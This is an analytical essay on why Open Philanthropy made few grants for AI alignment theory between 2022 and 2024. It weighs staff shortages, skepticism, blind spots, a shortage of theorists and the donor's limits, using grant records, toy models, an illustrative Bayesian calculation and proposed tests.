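The strength of the evidence depends on how rare successes are. In another online discussion, a researcher who had received early-career support compared funding unknown researchers to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machines pay by playing them. Funders had backed unknown researchers many times without getting any field-changing research, which the researcher called a small reason to raise the bar for funding them.

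Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that 2% of theory grants lead to a breakthrough and that 0.5% do. It makes fifty grants and gets no breakthrough. The chance of this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if the higher figure is right, and 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, if the lower one is. The funder should therefore lower its confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 32%. Theory could still be worth funding if a breakthrough would be valuable enough.

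Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers flinch from the hard part of a problem. They see no way to begin, turn to something easier, and then find a reason for the change. He blames this partly on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In his view, the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, but the clubs mostly attract ordinary science undergraduates.

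Wentworth took it as given that the field had drifted, and wrote that his post was not meant to convince doubters. A later reviewer replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. One of the organisers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, found his blanket dismissals silly and considered research on debate, Bob's subject, vitally important. Another researcher pointed out that when the early language model GPT-2 appeared, it was unclear whether its made-up article about unicorns was a first step towards human-level AI or just an amusement. Wentworth acknowledges that an easy direction can turn out to be the right one.

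This mechanism is mostly conjecture when applied to Open Philanthropy. The funder gave MIRI a much larger grant in 2017 while still doubting most of its research, so it could fund theory without steady results. No published refusal from 2020 to 2023 cites a lack of milestones.

*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's decision to give the group $25,000. The donor argued that some of the basic research PIBBSS supported was unlikely to prove useful, but might be critical if alignment turned out to be unusually hard or if there was more time than the donor expected. A program officer could make the same argument, but would also have to persuade a senior colleague.

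### Credentials and trusted referees

A program officer who can't follow the mathematics can still check a theorist's qualifications and ask respected people for their opinion. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) quotes a grantmaker's questions about applicants, including what their references look like and how strongly past colleagues endorse them.

Theorists outside universities may do badly on these checks. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. If such an applicant also lacks well-known collaborators, the application looks risky. A refusal then makes it harder to build a track record, so the next application looks risky too. Hazell notes that funders are more willing to give money when someone can find and vet good opportunities. A subject that nobody on the staff can vet may therefore get little money even if nobody has decided against funding it.

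One outside researcher's praise was the main reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017, which is direct evidence that a referee's standing mattered to the funder. Relying on referees helped theory in that case. It may have hurt theorists without such a supporter, but this is only an inference.

Referees can also damage a whole field's reputation. In a review posted under *The Field of AI Alignment*, someone MIRI had once supported wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. The reviewer still considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment. A funder that treated MIRI as the authority could easily have given up on other theorists whose ideas were quite different from MIRI's.

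*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* criticises Open Philanthropy as "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and recommends that it hire some of the very rare people who can judge conceptual research on technical merit. The reviewer has maintained a list of AI safety funders for several years but had looked only briefly at Open Philanthropy's grants. Hiring may not solve the problem. A commenter elsewhere pointed out that investors who can't pick unusual projects may hire specialists to do it, but they choose the specialists by their own taste, so the specialists end up picking whatever pleases the investors.

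### Who can judge agent foundations

Theorists disagree about who should make these decisions. In the discussion of early-career grants, one participant wanted funders to rely more on experienced alignment researchers and less on grantmakers. Each established researcher might receive five tokens, and could use each one to fund a newcomer for at least two years without justifying the choice. Mentors would follow how the newcomers' thinking developed, and would value a perceptive criticism of an existing idea as highly as a new proposal.

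The same participant thought that most people who set out to study agent foundations miss many of its deeper lessons. If so, a program officer who reads a few papers has little chance of judging the field well. A commenter on *What just happened?* likewise argued for trusting the leading researchers. Most people don't expect agent foundations to produce anything nearly as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. The commenter thought the leading researchers would disagree, and that they see most clearly how to develop such a theory.

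But these researchers have spent years on the subject and may be too optimistic about it. The reviewer who defended the goals of agent foundations accused MIRI of being something of an echo chamber and of giving too little attention to earlier research. A funder that let insiders choose all the grants could replace one isolated group with another.

LTFF took a middle course. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, the fund's part-time managers always included several people who knew AI safety well, and usually some who worked in the field. They understood the research well enough to recognise some good theory, but they also had to compare it with everything else the fund could support.

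### Refusals that nobody revisits

If a few huge successes justify all the other grants, a funder's worst mistakes may be its refusals. Somebody will probably notice a failed grant when the grantee asks for more money. But a refused theorist finds money elsewhere or leaves the field, and unless the staff check what happened later, they learn nothing from the refusal and may go on rejecting similar people for the same bad reason.

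It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever made such checks. In 2023, Cotra's team was too busy to do the follow-up she wanted on its large grants, so it probably wasn't studying old refusals. Apart Research, a technical safety group, has complained that Open Philanthropy's staff engaged with it only to a limited extent and that it didn't get the chance to respond to their uncertainties. This suggests at least some applicants couldn't correct the staff's mistakes.

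Still, this mechanism is a conjecture based mainly on the lack of a published review of refusals. Such a review could exist internally. In an interview about grantmaking fellowships, one speaker said that staff will happily share internal information with a fellow but don't want to put it online, where a journalist might write a hostile story about it.

### The comparison with traditional foundations

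The most detailed critique of the funders' procedures comes from AI policy. In June 2025, the head of an advocacy group that had run out of money compared AI safety funders with the traditional grantmakers he had worked for. He was not a neutral observer, since Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had all rejected his group's applications.

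For five years he had helped run yearly grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. They could earn up to eight, for example, for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored anything that required judgement, and everyone could see the final scores. When Open Philanthropy turned down his advocacy group, it praised the group's policy ideas and expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", but gave no scores or benchmarks.

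He found nobody working on AI safety grants at the five funders who had been a grantmaker at a traditional philanthropy. He also used public profiles to count how many of the staff had a background in political advocacy and how many in research. He gave partial weight to people who were hard to classify:

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear experience of political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
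| Possible experience of political advocacy | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives almost four researchers for every advocate. He thought it was the most likely reason the field had about three researchers for every advocate in American AI policy. The weights are his own rough choices, and the second row appears to include jobs that Longview had not yet filled.

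The census applies to theory only by analogy. Where he could tell the teams apart, he counted governance staff and left out the technical grantmakers who would have judged mathematical proposals. He also defined academic-style research as work with long documents that are usually abstract, conceptual or exploratory. If people favour what resembles their own past work, staff with a background in such research should have been unusually friendly to theory. His argument applies to theory only if people favour the particular kind of research they have done, so that experimenters favour experiments.

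The procedures he recommends could make Wentworth's problem worse. He wanted funders to score at least some countable things, such as papers or meetings per dollar, and Bob would score higher than Alice on most such measures. When a grantmaker objected that applicants would game the scores, he answered that funders could add more factors and overrule the total if they explained why. This may work for homeless shelters, where people broadly agree on what a good result is, but theorists and their critics don't agree on what counts as progress in agent foundations.

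Other parts of his proposal would suit theory better. He wanted funders to explain each decision to the applicant, which would let a theorist point out a misunderstanding. In another discussion he suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from other fields to assess budgets and organisation, with part-time advisers to judge the research.

### What Open Philanthropy did to check its views

Open Philanthropy made more effort to hear opposing views than some of its critics acknowledge. It examined agent foundations closely and funded MIRI despite its advisers' doubts. When Open Philanthropy posted its 2025 guide to research areas on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment theorists write, it asked readers for feedback on its priorities within and across those areas. Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest, so a theorist without credentials could find out with little effort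 whether the staff were interested.

Senior staff also knew that people were unhappy. By then Muehlhauser had already written his public reply to misconceptions about the funder.

The organisation had changed its mind on bigger questions than this one. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had revised his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community and what promising ideas tend to look like. He had first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people in what became that community. Their arguments eventually persuaded him, but an outsider might have had to wait years for a similar change of mind.

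These efforts are stronger evidence against a blind spot for agent foundations than for learning theory. The 2016 review didn't cover singular learning theory, and the invitation for feedback came after the staff had drawn up their list of areas. By then they had also come to favour one kind of theory, so the invitation is little evidence of what they had noticed in 2022.

### What would refute the charge

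Critics can make almost any evidence fit the idea of a blind spot. If the staff didn't examine a kind of theory, critics can say they overlooked it. If the staff examined it and weren't convinced, critics can say they must have asked the wrong advisers, and if the staff funded it later, that they were correcting their mistake.

Wentworth's idea of flinching has the same weakness, because he expects people who lose one excuse to find another. A commenter suggested a test: if the research agendas Wentworth criticises are doomed, he should be able to convince the people who favour them. The commenter was pretty sure he couldn't, but Wentworth could reply that those people were flinching from his arguments too. Experimenters could also accuse theorists of flinching, since theorists may prefer elegant problems to avoid the messiness of real neural networks.

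A critic has to specify what the staff failed to see, and when, for the charge to be testable. For example, a critic could claim that between 2021 and 2023 nobody who handled technical grants at Open Philanthropy knew why singular learning theory might be useful for safety. A memo from those years would refute this claim if it described the research accurately and gave a reason for not funding it. Even a bad reason would be enough, because it would show that the staff had seen the research and misjudged it.

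To test the broader charge, Open Philanthropy's successor could give a random sample of refused theory proposals to several judges, some sympathetic to theory and some not, without telling them who had applied. The judges would assess the proposals against the funder's own aims, using only the information available at the time. If they found almost nothing the funder should have supported, there would be little reason to think it had overlooked good theory among its applicants. The successor would still need to ask theorists who had never applied, because the sample would not cover them.

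## Other explanations: few fundable proposals and the donor's own limits

Perhaps there was not much theory to fund. One participant in an online discussion in late 2024 suggested this about technical safety research in general. Open Philanthropy's website listed only two technical grantmakers, and most of the grants seemed to go to a few groups, such as MATS and Apollo Research, and to scattered academics. Critics took this as a sign that a powerful funder was shutting people out, but the participant thought the field was still very small and that "there are just not that many exciting funding opportunities".

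The critic replied that Open Philanthropy was by far the field's biggest funder, with technical grants of around $50 million a year. The whole field spent closer to $400 million, but the other main employers were the companies building advanced AI, whose incentives the critic distrusted. The critic also doubted that Wentworth or several well-known agent foundations researchers could get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they considered most important. This was a guess, and the critic cited no rejected application from any of them. The two agreed that people often overestimate how much technical research Open Philanthropy funds.

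Another participant pointed out that many early safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, no longer needed grants because they had jobs at AI companies or in government. If experienced theorists take such jobs, fewer are left elsewhere to start a theory group and train others.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave some support to both explanations. While setting up the new technical team, Favaloro wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants too much over the previous year or two. But when staff looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. A year or so earlier, Ajeya Cotra had thought that more staff could readily double the team's giving. Both explanations could be right if many good projects needed help before they were ready for a grant, such as a theorist with a promising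 idea but no colleagues, budget or legal entity.

### How many theorists there were

The best available headcount suggests that there were very few. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 620 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025. These are the theory groups on its list:

| Organisation | Category in the dataset | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
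| Dovetail Research | agent foundations | 5 |
| CORAL | agent foundations | 2 |
| Orthogonal | agent foundations | 1 |
| Alignment Research Center | theoretical AI safety | 4 |
| Timaeus | interpretability | 8 |

The eight people in agent foundations make up 1.3% of the total, and all twenty make up 3.2%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have added another ten, but the dataset lists its technical research as ending in 2024 and classes it as an advocacy group from then on. The technical field as a whole had roughly doubled since 2022.

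The count is too low, especially for theory. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method misses independent researchers and academics who don't call their work AI safety. Of the six theory recipients in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), only CORAL and Timaeus appear in the dataset. The dataset also includes Apart Research twice, which raises the total.

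Suppose there were sixty theorists, three times as many as in the table, and half of them deserved funding. At $150,000 each, those thirty would have cost $4.5 million a year, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety in 2024. A shortage of theorists can therefore explain why theory would always have been a small part of the budget, but not why the clearest theory grant of the period, to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), came to only $625,000 a year. Small funders were also finding theorists to support.

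Open Philanthropy may have needed people who could lead an organisation more than it needed individual theorists. Its typical grant was large, and whoever receives a large grant has to hire and manage people and set a research plan. The table lists one person at Orthogonal and two at CORAL. Resolution has since described founders as scarce. This version of the supply explanation fits the record better, though it relies partly on Open Philanthropy's preference for large grants and not only on which theorists were available.

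### Theorists who never applied

A small number of applications doesn't show that there were few good candidates. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only around 10% of the higher-rated applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. The technical team had no application form that year, which probably partly explains why so few had applied to both.

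Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies that it received roughly 870 in those sixteen months. These applications cover every subject the fund supported, so they don't show how many theorists were asking for money. But hundreds of people in the wider field were clearly looking for grants of a size that suits theorists. Most of them probably never came to Open Philanthropy's attention, since LTFF referred only two applications to other funders.

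According to the critic in the late-2024 discussion, ARC had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest between Christiano and Cotra, and could probably have got funding otherwise. If so, the lack of a new grant to ARC after November 2022 is poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of heuristic arguments. The critic added that ARC and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had taken a very large share of the money available from other donors. That would have left less for theorists who depended on those donors.

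### Low supply as a result of low funding

A funder that waits for a field to grow before supporting it may wait a long time. People considering a career in alignment theory can see what current researchers live on. If those researchers live on one-year stipends, many capable people will take a permanent job at an AI company when offered one. Those who leave can't train newcomers or found organisations, so the funder sees fewer good proposals the next year.

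A toy model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose six people start full-time work on theory each year, and a fraction q of all theorists leave each year. The field settles at

N = 6 ÷ q.

If six people enter the field each year and insecure funding drives away 30% of theorists annually, the field settles at 20 people. If longer grants reduce that rate to 10%, it settles at 60 with the same number of entrants.

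The field grows slowly, from 20 people to only 24 one year after the longer grants begin and about 31 after three years. A funder that tried such grants for a year and then counted proposals could easily conclude that money made little difference. The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many theorists leave because of funding.

Funding doesn't always lead to more researchers. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that worked partly on AI safety. The Oxford faculty it belonged to had little administrative capacity to recruit people and then imposed hiring freezes, so much of the grant remained unspent. The institute closed in 2024. Theorists at other universities may face similar obstacles, which a grant can't remove unless the university cooperates.

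### The FTX Future Fund

For part of 2022, the field seemed to be gaining a second very large funder alongside Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz later recalled that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening". An Open Philanthropy grantmaker could reasonably have expected the FTX Future Fund to support some of the unusual research that Open Philanthropy didn't.

There is no direct evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy held back from funding theory for this reason, and it is unclear how much the Future Fund gave to theorists. The fund's collapse that November should have made Open Philanthropy's support for theory more valuable, so if staff had been leaving theory to the Future Fund, they had good reason to reconsider in 2023.

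Moskovitz wrote that FTX's collapse had also damaged his reputation. The existence of a second foundation had not protected him, he said, because outsiders saw him as another follower of the worldview of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) announced in June that the foundation would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. He apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. He also warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", and that staff would face more constraints.

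In his post, he named only one area, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring. In the discussion that followed, others named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Groups connected to the rationalist community, which grew up around the LessWrong forum, also lost support, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum.

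Moskovitz objected to the idea that he was only protecting his reputation. He wrote that grants also used up his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which were more limited than his money. He was willing to accept this for work he believed in, but was tired of defending grants he didn't fully endorse. He hoped other donors would take over the areas he was leaving, and thought AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' attention.

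Moskovitz's comments also help explain why Open Philanthropy might not have handed a theory budget to outside experts. He had once proposed giving money to an independent regranting organisation so that he would no longer be responsible for its choices. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree. As an example, he described the anger he faced in San Francisco over a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported the politician. Someone with that experience might well hesitate to let ten theorists spend his money as they liked. By 2026, though, he was willing to let Lightcone Commons' evaluators do something similar.

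### Whose judgement the grants reflected

The change made Open Philanthropy's grants harder to interpret. Replying to Berger's announcement, a critic argued that staff could no longer recommend a significant share of the grants they thought most valuable, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but considered "huge" a matter of judgement. He also confirmed that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had made the decision.

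Moskovitz said that he couldn't know everyone in the community, had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust by default, and didn't trust the judgement of Open Philanthropy's staff enough either.

The argument continued that November, after Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, tried to correct misconceptions about the funder. He called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible AI funders his team advised. When pressed on one exception, he acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy. A critic replied that people should stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" something, because the phrase hid the difference between what the staff would recommend and what the donor would pay for.

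That critic believed the two had once been nearly the same. Good Ventures had hardly ever rejected a recommendation, and until 2023 staff had said it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to turn down a grant most of them considered much better than average. Muehlhauser answered that this had never been true. He wrote that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote.

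This disagreement matters for alignment theory mainly because it bears on why theory received little funding before 2023, though neither account holds the donor responsible. If Good Ventures rarely rejected anything in those years, the thin funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy's own choices or from a lack of proposals. If Muehlhauser is right, some staff may have wanted to fund more theory and lost the argument internally.

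The most detailed case against the donor is in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure. He argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka had lost funding in the change and had been the main critic in the earlier online discussions, so the interview is not independent evidence. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

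In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka wrote that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was harmful even after allowing for Good Ventures' limits, though he was much less confident of this. He thought it would probably have done good if Karnofsky had continued to run it. Another commenter had read through roughly four years of its grants and found that almost all the ones that might help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. This is one reader's judgement, but it suggests that the change of leadership could have mattered as much as the donor's preferences.

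### Whether the donor excluded theory

The dates are the biggest problem for the donor explanation. Open Philanthropy's retreat from theory began in 2022, when MIRI's last grant ran out. Even Habryka's earliest date for the change at Good Ventures is about a year later. The critic in the late-2024 discussion also thought that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone on the list of excluded people, which would also mean the exclusions came later.

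Theory funding grew after the withdrawals. Even when the 2025 request for proposals set a high bar for research on agency, its stated reasons had nothing to do with the donor. A ceiling on total spending is not a good explanation either. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had in mind, yet technical AI safety grants more than tripled that year.

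Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy appears to have said that alignment theory was off limits. A critic came closest to saying so, citing decision theory, invertebrate suffering and mind uploading as examples of the neglected questions that had attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn. But the critic hadn't seen the full list of areas that Good Ventures was leaving.

Some theorists could still have lost funding because of where they worked. The same critic said several Open Philanthropy staff had told them that an organisation working in an excluded area would generally lose all its funding, with occasional exceptions if that area was a small part of its work. A theory group that also studied digital minds, or ran programmes for the rationalist community, might therefore have been ineligible however good its mathematics was. Others may have decided not to apply. Moskovitz accepted that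 his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future. Berger's update on these changes didn't mention alignment theory, which Open Philanthropy had already been openly inviting for months.

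## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Open Philanthropy made few theory grants between 2022 and 2024. All three explanations predict that, so counting the grants more carefully won't show which is right. The funder's admission in 2025 that it might lack the expertise to judge conceptual work won't either, because it could have truthfully written that whether it was understaffed, skeptical or inattentive.

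Better evidence would be something that one explanation makes unlikely. The table shows what each explanation would predict, if it were the only cause, about six things that someone could check in principle.

| Observation | Limited staff | Considered skepticism | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory grants after staff are added | rise, if a new person can judge theory | stay flat | stay flat, unless new staff bring new contacts |
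| Referral of theory proposals to other funders | common | rare or lukewarm | rare, since few proposals arrive |
| Use of regranting | attractive for theory | little used for theory | used, but within the same circle |
| Reasons recorded for refusals | no time, or another funder fits better | specific technical objections | no notes, or notes that misdescribe the research |
| Theory against equally speculative experiments | similar treatment | theory does worse | theory does worse if its authors lack contacts |
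| Response to new theoretical results | slow, whatever the result | prompt, if the result answers a stated objection | none until a trusted person mentions it |

### Which observations separate the explanations

Hiring is a good test of the first explanation, because if theory grants stay flat afterward, staff time probably wasn't the limit. But that result would barely separate the other two explanations. The new staff might have read the proposals and found them weak, or they might have come from the same circle as their colleagues and never received any. The test also depends on whom the funder hires. A specialist in evaluations adds little capacity for theory, so theory grants could stay flat even if a lack of expertise were the whole problem.

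The ideal test would be a change in staff numbers while the budget stayed the same. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a budget grew for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' opinions. Stimulus money let an American heart and lung research institute fund 165 projects that would normally have missed its cut-off. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared them with 458 projects that had met it and found no clear difference in citations per dollar. Open Philanthropy's technical staff and budget both grew in 2025, so that year is a poor test.

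The recorded reasons for grant refusals are the best evidence for distinguishing skepticism from a blind spot if they go into technical detail, but a general reason such as "fit" shows very little.

The one documented case of Open Philanthropy responding to new results is its larger grant to MIRI in 2017, which followed an outside researcher's praise. The grant fits two explanations: Open Philanthropy was skeptical of theory and met a good counterargument, or it notices theory only when someone it trusts points to it. A better test would be a result that answered one of Dewey's published objections but had no well-known supporter outside the theory community. A skeptic who followed the research would still take an interest in it, but a funder that relied on trusted people to point out theory would miss it.

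Theory should also be compared with equally speculative experiments, because funders may avoid risky research of every kind, not just theory. Clancy, in *Biases Against Risky Research*, assumes that high-risk proposals divide reviewers, so a funder that gives more weight to bad reviews than to good ones will reject many of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research funder. On each of four measures of risk, the riskiest tenth of grants were 4 to 11 percentage points less likely to be renewed than the safest tenth. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that some of this caution may be justified.

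The penalty was larger for novice investigators. A fair test would therefore compare a theory proposal with an experimental one that had a similar chance of failure, came from an applicant of similar standing and asked for a similar sum. If both did equally badly, caution about risk might explain the result without any doubts about theory. The evidence on novelty, as distinct from risk, is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a finding that scientists with more novel work got lower ratings from a Swiss funding programme, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novel grants won renewal more often.

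The 2025 request for proposals allows a partial comparison because it set a high bar for both research on agency and the design of more transparent language models. Open Philanthropy wanted people studying agency to have a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains", while people designing new models had to check that the result was easier to interpret. Only the agency condition ruled out people without a track record. The staff may have wanted that record because they doubted the theory, or because they had no other way to check it.

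It would be hard to argue that nobody at Open Philanthropy knew how funders come to miss polarising proposals. Clancy ran its Innovation Policy programme, according to the introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. However, there is no public sign that the technical team consulted him.

Referrals and regranting are weaker tests. A funder with no time should refer good theorists to other funders or pay someone else to choose among them, so failing to do either counts against lack of time as the explanation. But that failure wouldn't show whether staff doubted the work or gave it little attention, and the donor's worries about his reputation could have discouraged regranting whatever the staff thought. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request pointed applicants to other funders of AI safety research, but this doesn't show that staff recommended any particular theorist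 to those funders.

Discretionary grants might show whether Open Philanthropy's program staff wanted to fund theory but couldn't persuade their superiors. If so, theory should make up a larger share of discretionary grants than of ordinary ones. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, certain senior program staff can recommend grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval. People with such freedom sometimes choose differently from panels. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E, an American agency for advanced energy research, where programme directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance.

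### How skepticism can turn into a staff shortage

A funder's skepticism about theory may not appear in its reasons for declining proposals. Suppose it hires a specialist in evaluations because it expects more from evaluations than from theory. When theory proposals arrive, nobody on staff can assess them, so the staff decline them and truthfully cite a lack of expertise. Anyone who later reads the files will find a shortage of expertise and no sign of skepticism, because the skepticism affected only the hiring decision.

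Quite mild doubts are enough to produce this result. Suppose a specialist in either subject could place $5 million a year, and that grants for evaluations reliably do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the funder's least valuable grants. The gain from hiring the evaluations specialist is then

$5 million × (1.5 − 1) = $2.5 million a year.

Suppose theory grants have a probability p of doing three times as much good as the least valuable grants, and otherwise do none. A theory specialist would find out which is true and, in the bad case, leave the money for other uses. The expected gain is

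p × $5 million × (3 − 1) = p × $10 million a year.

The theory specialist is the better hire only if p is above 25%, so a funder that puts p at 20% hires for evaluations and one that puts it at 30% hires for theory. Although their estimates are close, a few years later the second funder has a theory programme and the first truthfully says that it can't judge theory.

A blind spot can also cause a shortage of specialist staff, because a funder won't try to hire specialists in a subject it doesn't know about. The shortage can then cause skepticism, if staff who can't recognise good theory fund a few weak projects and are disappointed.

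The order of events could help tell these explanations apart. If Open Philanthropy ranked theory low in a 2021 planning memo, before its technical staff left, that would suggest skepticism came first. If it ranked theory high and then failed to find a specialist, the shortage probably came first. Cotra's 2023 advertisement for a specialist is weak evidence for the shortage.

### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

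Bayes' rule can combine several observations. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the observation if that explanation is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Both observations in this example are hypothetical, and their likelihoods are invented.

| | Limited staff | Skepticism | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
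| Likelihood that theory grants stay flat after hiring | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after seeing flat grants | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Likelihood of written technical reasons for refusals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after seeing both | 12% | 71% | 18% |

Since the starting probabilities are equal, the first step only requires dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.4. For limited staff, 0.2 ÷ 1.4 is about 14%. Flat grants leave skepticism and a blind spot level because both make flat grants equally likely. The written reasons then separate them, since skepticism makes such reasons four times as likely as a blind spot does. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

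Theory funding rose after Open Philanthropy hired Jake Mendel. On the same assumptions, an increase has a likelihood of 0.8 under the limited-staff explanation and 0.4 under each of the other two, which would put limited staff at 50% and the others at 25% each. But the budget also grew, which made an increase more likely under every explanation, so the probabilities should shift less than this.

The 71% is less reliable than it looks because the calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true. A skeptical funder may also have a real staff shortage that it created itself. If this combination is added as a fourth possibility, all four start at 25%, and the combination has likelihoods of 0.5 for the flat grants and 0.7 for the written reasons, then skepticism alone ends at 47% and the combination at 34%. The evidence still favours some role for skepticism, at 81% in total, but is much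 less informative about whether more staff would have helped.

The calculation also assumes the two observations are independent once the explanation is known, which may be wrong. New staff who turn down theory proposals have more time to write down why, whatever originally caused the neglect. If this raises the likelihood of written reasons to 0.6 under both the limited-staff and blind-spot explanations, the final probability of skepticism is only 50%. Someone who treated ten related documents as independent could become almost certain of any explanation they had slightly favoured at the start.

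### The missing records

Most of the useful records are at Coefficient Giving, but outsiders could find partial substitutes for many of them.

| Record | Who holds it | What an outsider could use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal notes | Coefficient Giving, if staff wrote any | rejection emails that theorists have kept |
| Referral logs | Coefficient Giving and the funders it wrote to | the other funders' recollections and files |
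| Hiring criteria | Coefficient Giving | old job advertisements and candidates' accounts |
| Adviser lists | Coefficient Giving and the advisers | advisers' public statements |
| Refused theory proposals | Coefficient Giving and the applicants | copies from the applicants |
| Blind re-review of those proposals | nobody yet | a smaller review of proposals that theorists volunteer |

Some of these records may never have existed. Coefficient Giving says that, early in an investigation, an investigator who wants to pursue a potential grant writes it up for senior staff, so one who loses interest after a single conversation may write nothing. On an application page from about 2023, Open Philanthropy said that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for them and might not reply. A theorist who got no reply would have no refusal to show. Organisations also destroy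 records deliberately. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, even NIH employees can't study the full set of reviewers' scores for a proposal, because the NIH destroys them to protect confidentiality.

The adviser lists may be important because advisers influenced both which proposals reached the staff and what the staff thought of them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that the organisation gave strong weight to the views of its technical advisers on AI. In 2023 Cotra was spending much of her time on existing grants and on opportunities that advisers had referred to her. If none of the advisers knew any learning theory, the case for a blind spot would be stronger.

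Coefficient Giving should also have a good record of demand for grants in 2025. Open Philanthropy called that year's request for proposals "partly an experiment" to learn how much funding researchers wanted, and encouraged them to apply even if they were unsure about accepting a grant. A count of applications by topic, with the share funded, would show whether theorists applied and how they fared. The count would probably understate interest in agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy advised anyone with a choice of topics to avoid those with a high bar.

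An independent researcher could ask to read the theory files in confidence and publish only totals, so Coefficient Giving wouldn't have to publish the files themselves. Karnofsky said in 2016 that the organisation would share more information with particular people if there was a specific reason and it trusted them to keep it confidential.

Without that access, an outsider could ask theorists for their old proposals and any replies they received. The sample would be biased, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer and those who have left the field are hard to find. The later careers of refused theorists would be misleading too, because outsiders mostly see the ones whom small funders kept going, and those were probably better than average. Timaeus did well after regrantors rescued it, but its success is weak evidence about a typical theorist who found no money.

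### A blind re-review of old proposals

Open Philanthropy did something similar in medicine. In October 2016 it invited scientists to send it the proposals that the NIH had just declined under a programme for high-risk research. Youngs (2017), in *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*, called this "piggybacking" on a government programme. More than half of the programme's original applicants responded, and most of them were willing to include the NIH's reviews.

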